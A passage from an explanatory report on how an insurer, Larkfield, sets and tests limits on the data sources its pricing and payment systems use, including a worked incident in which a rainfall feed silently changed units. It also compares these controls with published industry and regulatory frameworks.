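A real insurer would have to replace all these limits with its own. To set a maximum age for rainfall readings, it could recalculate last year's prices using readings one, two and three hours old. At Larkfield, the price is wrong by more than 10% in 1% of cases with one-hour-old readings, 4% with two-hour-old readings and 9% with three-hour-old readings. Larkfield can tolerate errors that large in 5% of cases, so it sets the limit at two hours.

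To set the range, the organisation looks at ten years of hourly readings, about 87,600 in all. The highest is 41 mm, so a limit of 60 mm leaves some room for a worse storm. Ten years may include very few extreme storms, and the climate may change, so the limit needs a yearly review.

If the policy allowed invoices to differ from the order by up to 5%, a handler would have to investigate about five a week, based on last year's figures (240 of 4,800 invoices). A 10% limit would reduce that work but let a dishonest firm add €800 to an €8,000 bill without an investigation.

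Past records are good for estimating false alarms but not attacks. Even if Larkfield found no fraud in those 4,800 invoices, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,600, or higher if its staff missed any. The false invoices in the clerk's queue are a better test, as long as whoever writes them keeps up with new kinds of fraud.

### One Saturday with a faulty feed

At 06:00 one Saturday, the weather agency updates its software and starts sending rainfall in tenths of a millimetre without telling anyone. It is dry at the time, and zero is the same in either unit, so the feed looks normal for three hours.

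| Time | Actual rain | Reading received | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 0.3 mm | 3 | The reading passes, and prices rise slightly |
| 10:00 | 2.9 mm | 29 | The reading passes, and prices rise sharply. It is also high enough to trigger 60 payouts worth €120,000, but the second provider reports 2.9 mm, so the payout software holds them |
| 11:00 | 21.4 mm | 214 | The range check rejects the reading and quarantines the feed. The model falls back on the 10:00 reading, and an analyst gets an alert |
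| 11:25 | | | The analyst compares the two providers and finds that every wet reading is ten times too high. She moves pricing to the second provider |
| 12:00 | 6.8 mm | 68 | The reading goes into quarantine |
| 13:00 | | | The agency confirms the change of unit |
| 14:00 | | | The log identifies 32 policies that Larkfield sold using the 09:00 or 10:00 reading |
| 15:00 | | | Staff reprice the 32 policies, refund €1,023 in total and cancel the held payouts |
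| 16:00 | | | The agency returns to millimetres and resends the day's readings |
| Sunday, 16:30 | | | The head of pricing re-admits the feed |

The fallback value was also wrong, but it had passed the checks because 29 mm is a believable amount of rain for one hour. For 25 minutes, the quarantine therefore left customers paying too much. If the analyst had missed the alert, the time limit would have stopped the model from quoting at noon, when the 10:00 reading turned two hours old.

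Comparing the agency's stations with one another would not have revealed the fault, because they all received the same update. Comparing Larkfield's prices with its rivals' might not have worked either, because other insurers may buy the same feed. Imsirovic warned the regulators that one weakness in a shared provider can affect many companies at once.

Tracing was quick because Larkfield had logged the reading behind each price. Without the log, staff would have had to reprice every policy sold since the update. Larkfield sold 12 of the affected policies between 09:00 and 10:00, with an average overcharge of €4. The average was €60 for the next 15 and €15 for the five sold after 11:00. But refunds don't reach people who saw a high price and left. Larkfield can send a corrected quote to those who gave an email address, but some will already have bought cover elsewhere or gone without.

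Re-admission took a full day because Larkfield required 24 new readings to pass the checks and agree with the second provider. Larkfield also checked the readings that the agency had resent for Saturday morning, because on a dry Sunday all 24 new readings would have been zero and matched the second provider's, whatever unit the agency was using.

The review afterwards also found that the payout software had detected the disagreement at 10:00 but had no way to alert the pricing system. If it had quarantined the feed for both systems, Larkfield would have avoided nearly all the overcharging. Imsirovic told the regulators that a monitoring dashboard that never changes anything is weak evidence of good governance, and Larkfield's 10:00 warning had much the same weakness. Larkfield now quarantines the feed in both systems when either detects a disagreement.

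### Comparison with published controls

The closest published match to Larkfield's testable rules is *RAG Source Integrity Validation*, an unofficial GitHub project for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. It recommends a named owner for each source, a log of citations, and an alert when a document is 90 days old, or 30 days for regulatory content. According to the project, the Microsoft tools lack built-in hash checks and drift detection, so a firm must add them itself. The alert periods could suit Larkfield's policy documents but would be far too long for rainfall data.

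That project's rules get stricter as more people use an agent. For example, personal agents need a yearly review of their sources, while customer-facing ones need formal approval. Larkfield bases its rules on what an agent can do. This seems safer, because a tool with one user could still make a large payment.

Letting Larkfield's claims assistant search the open web would break FINOS's rule against using unvetted sources in production. The rule applies at all four of the catalogue's levels of data sensitivity, with no exception for background reading. Open search is a reasonable risk for Larkfield because the assistant can do so little, but a firm that has promised to follow FINOS would have to limit searches to approved sites.

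NAIC's draft supplement is a set of optional questions that regulators can ask insurers. The August version includes a table of 25 kinds of data, with weather in row 24, where the insurer states how the model uses each kind and which company supplied it. Larkfield could copy those answers from its register. The table doesn't cover who can write to a source, how old its data may be or what happens when it fails, so an insurer could complete it correctly and still have no plan for a Saturday like Larkfield's. The instructions focus on data used to develop a model, so they may not cover pages that an assistant finds by live search.

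Some insurers think even this is too much. In comments collected in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), the American Council of Life Insurers asked NAIC to remove the data table, and one insurer said it might not have the details for AI that it licenses from a vendor. Another letter to NAIC called the table an "overly burdensome manual process". The burden is small for Larkfield's three sources, but at two hours per source, a company with 400 sources would need 800 hours. It could start with the sources that can move money. Version 7.0 similarly limits the table to data used in high-risk models, and the working group planned to present it for adoption in November 2026. Missing vendor details are a more serious problem, since an insurer that doesn't know where its data comes from can't tell whether two sources are independent.

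Colorado has made some controls compulsory. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers life, private car and health insurers that use external consumer data. According to Actuarial Review, the rule requires board-level governance, names data about people's driving as external consumer data, and gave insurers until 1 July 2026 to comply fully. It would not apply to Larkfield's rain and home cover, but it would apply to car insurance priced from driving data.

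### How many organisations work like this?

The evidence from insurance is anecdotal. Imsirovic told the regulators that insurers' most consistent answer when he asks about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He bases this mostly on conversations and hasn't seen much documentation, and AM Best has no official process for collecting such data. He also said that agents are mostly in early pilots and that most of those he sees do low-stakes work, so few insurers may yet have anything like Larkfield's payment agent.

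These remarks cover only one industry, and they can't be used to estimate how many insurers keep a source register, test their limits or practise removing a feed. They do suggest that companies that say "a human is in the loop" are often describing a policy that nobody has checked. Imsirovic would ask a company for an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process.

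The NAIC's pilot, in which 12 states have tried the questions on insurers, may produce better evidence. However, its survey covers companies' experience of the pilot, and the states chose the companies, so the results may not represent the industry. The insurers' answers about their data and controls would be the most useful evidence, but the states will keep those answers confidential.
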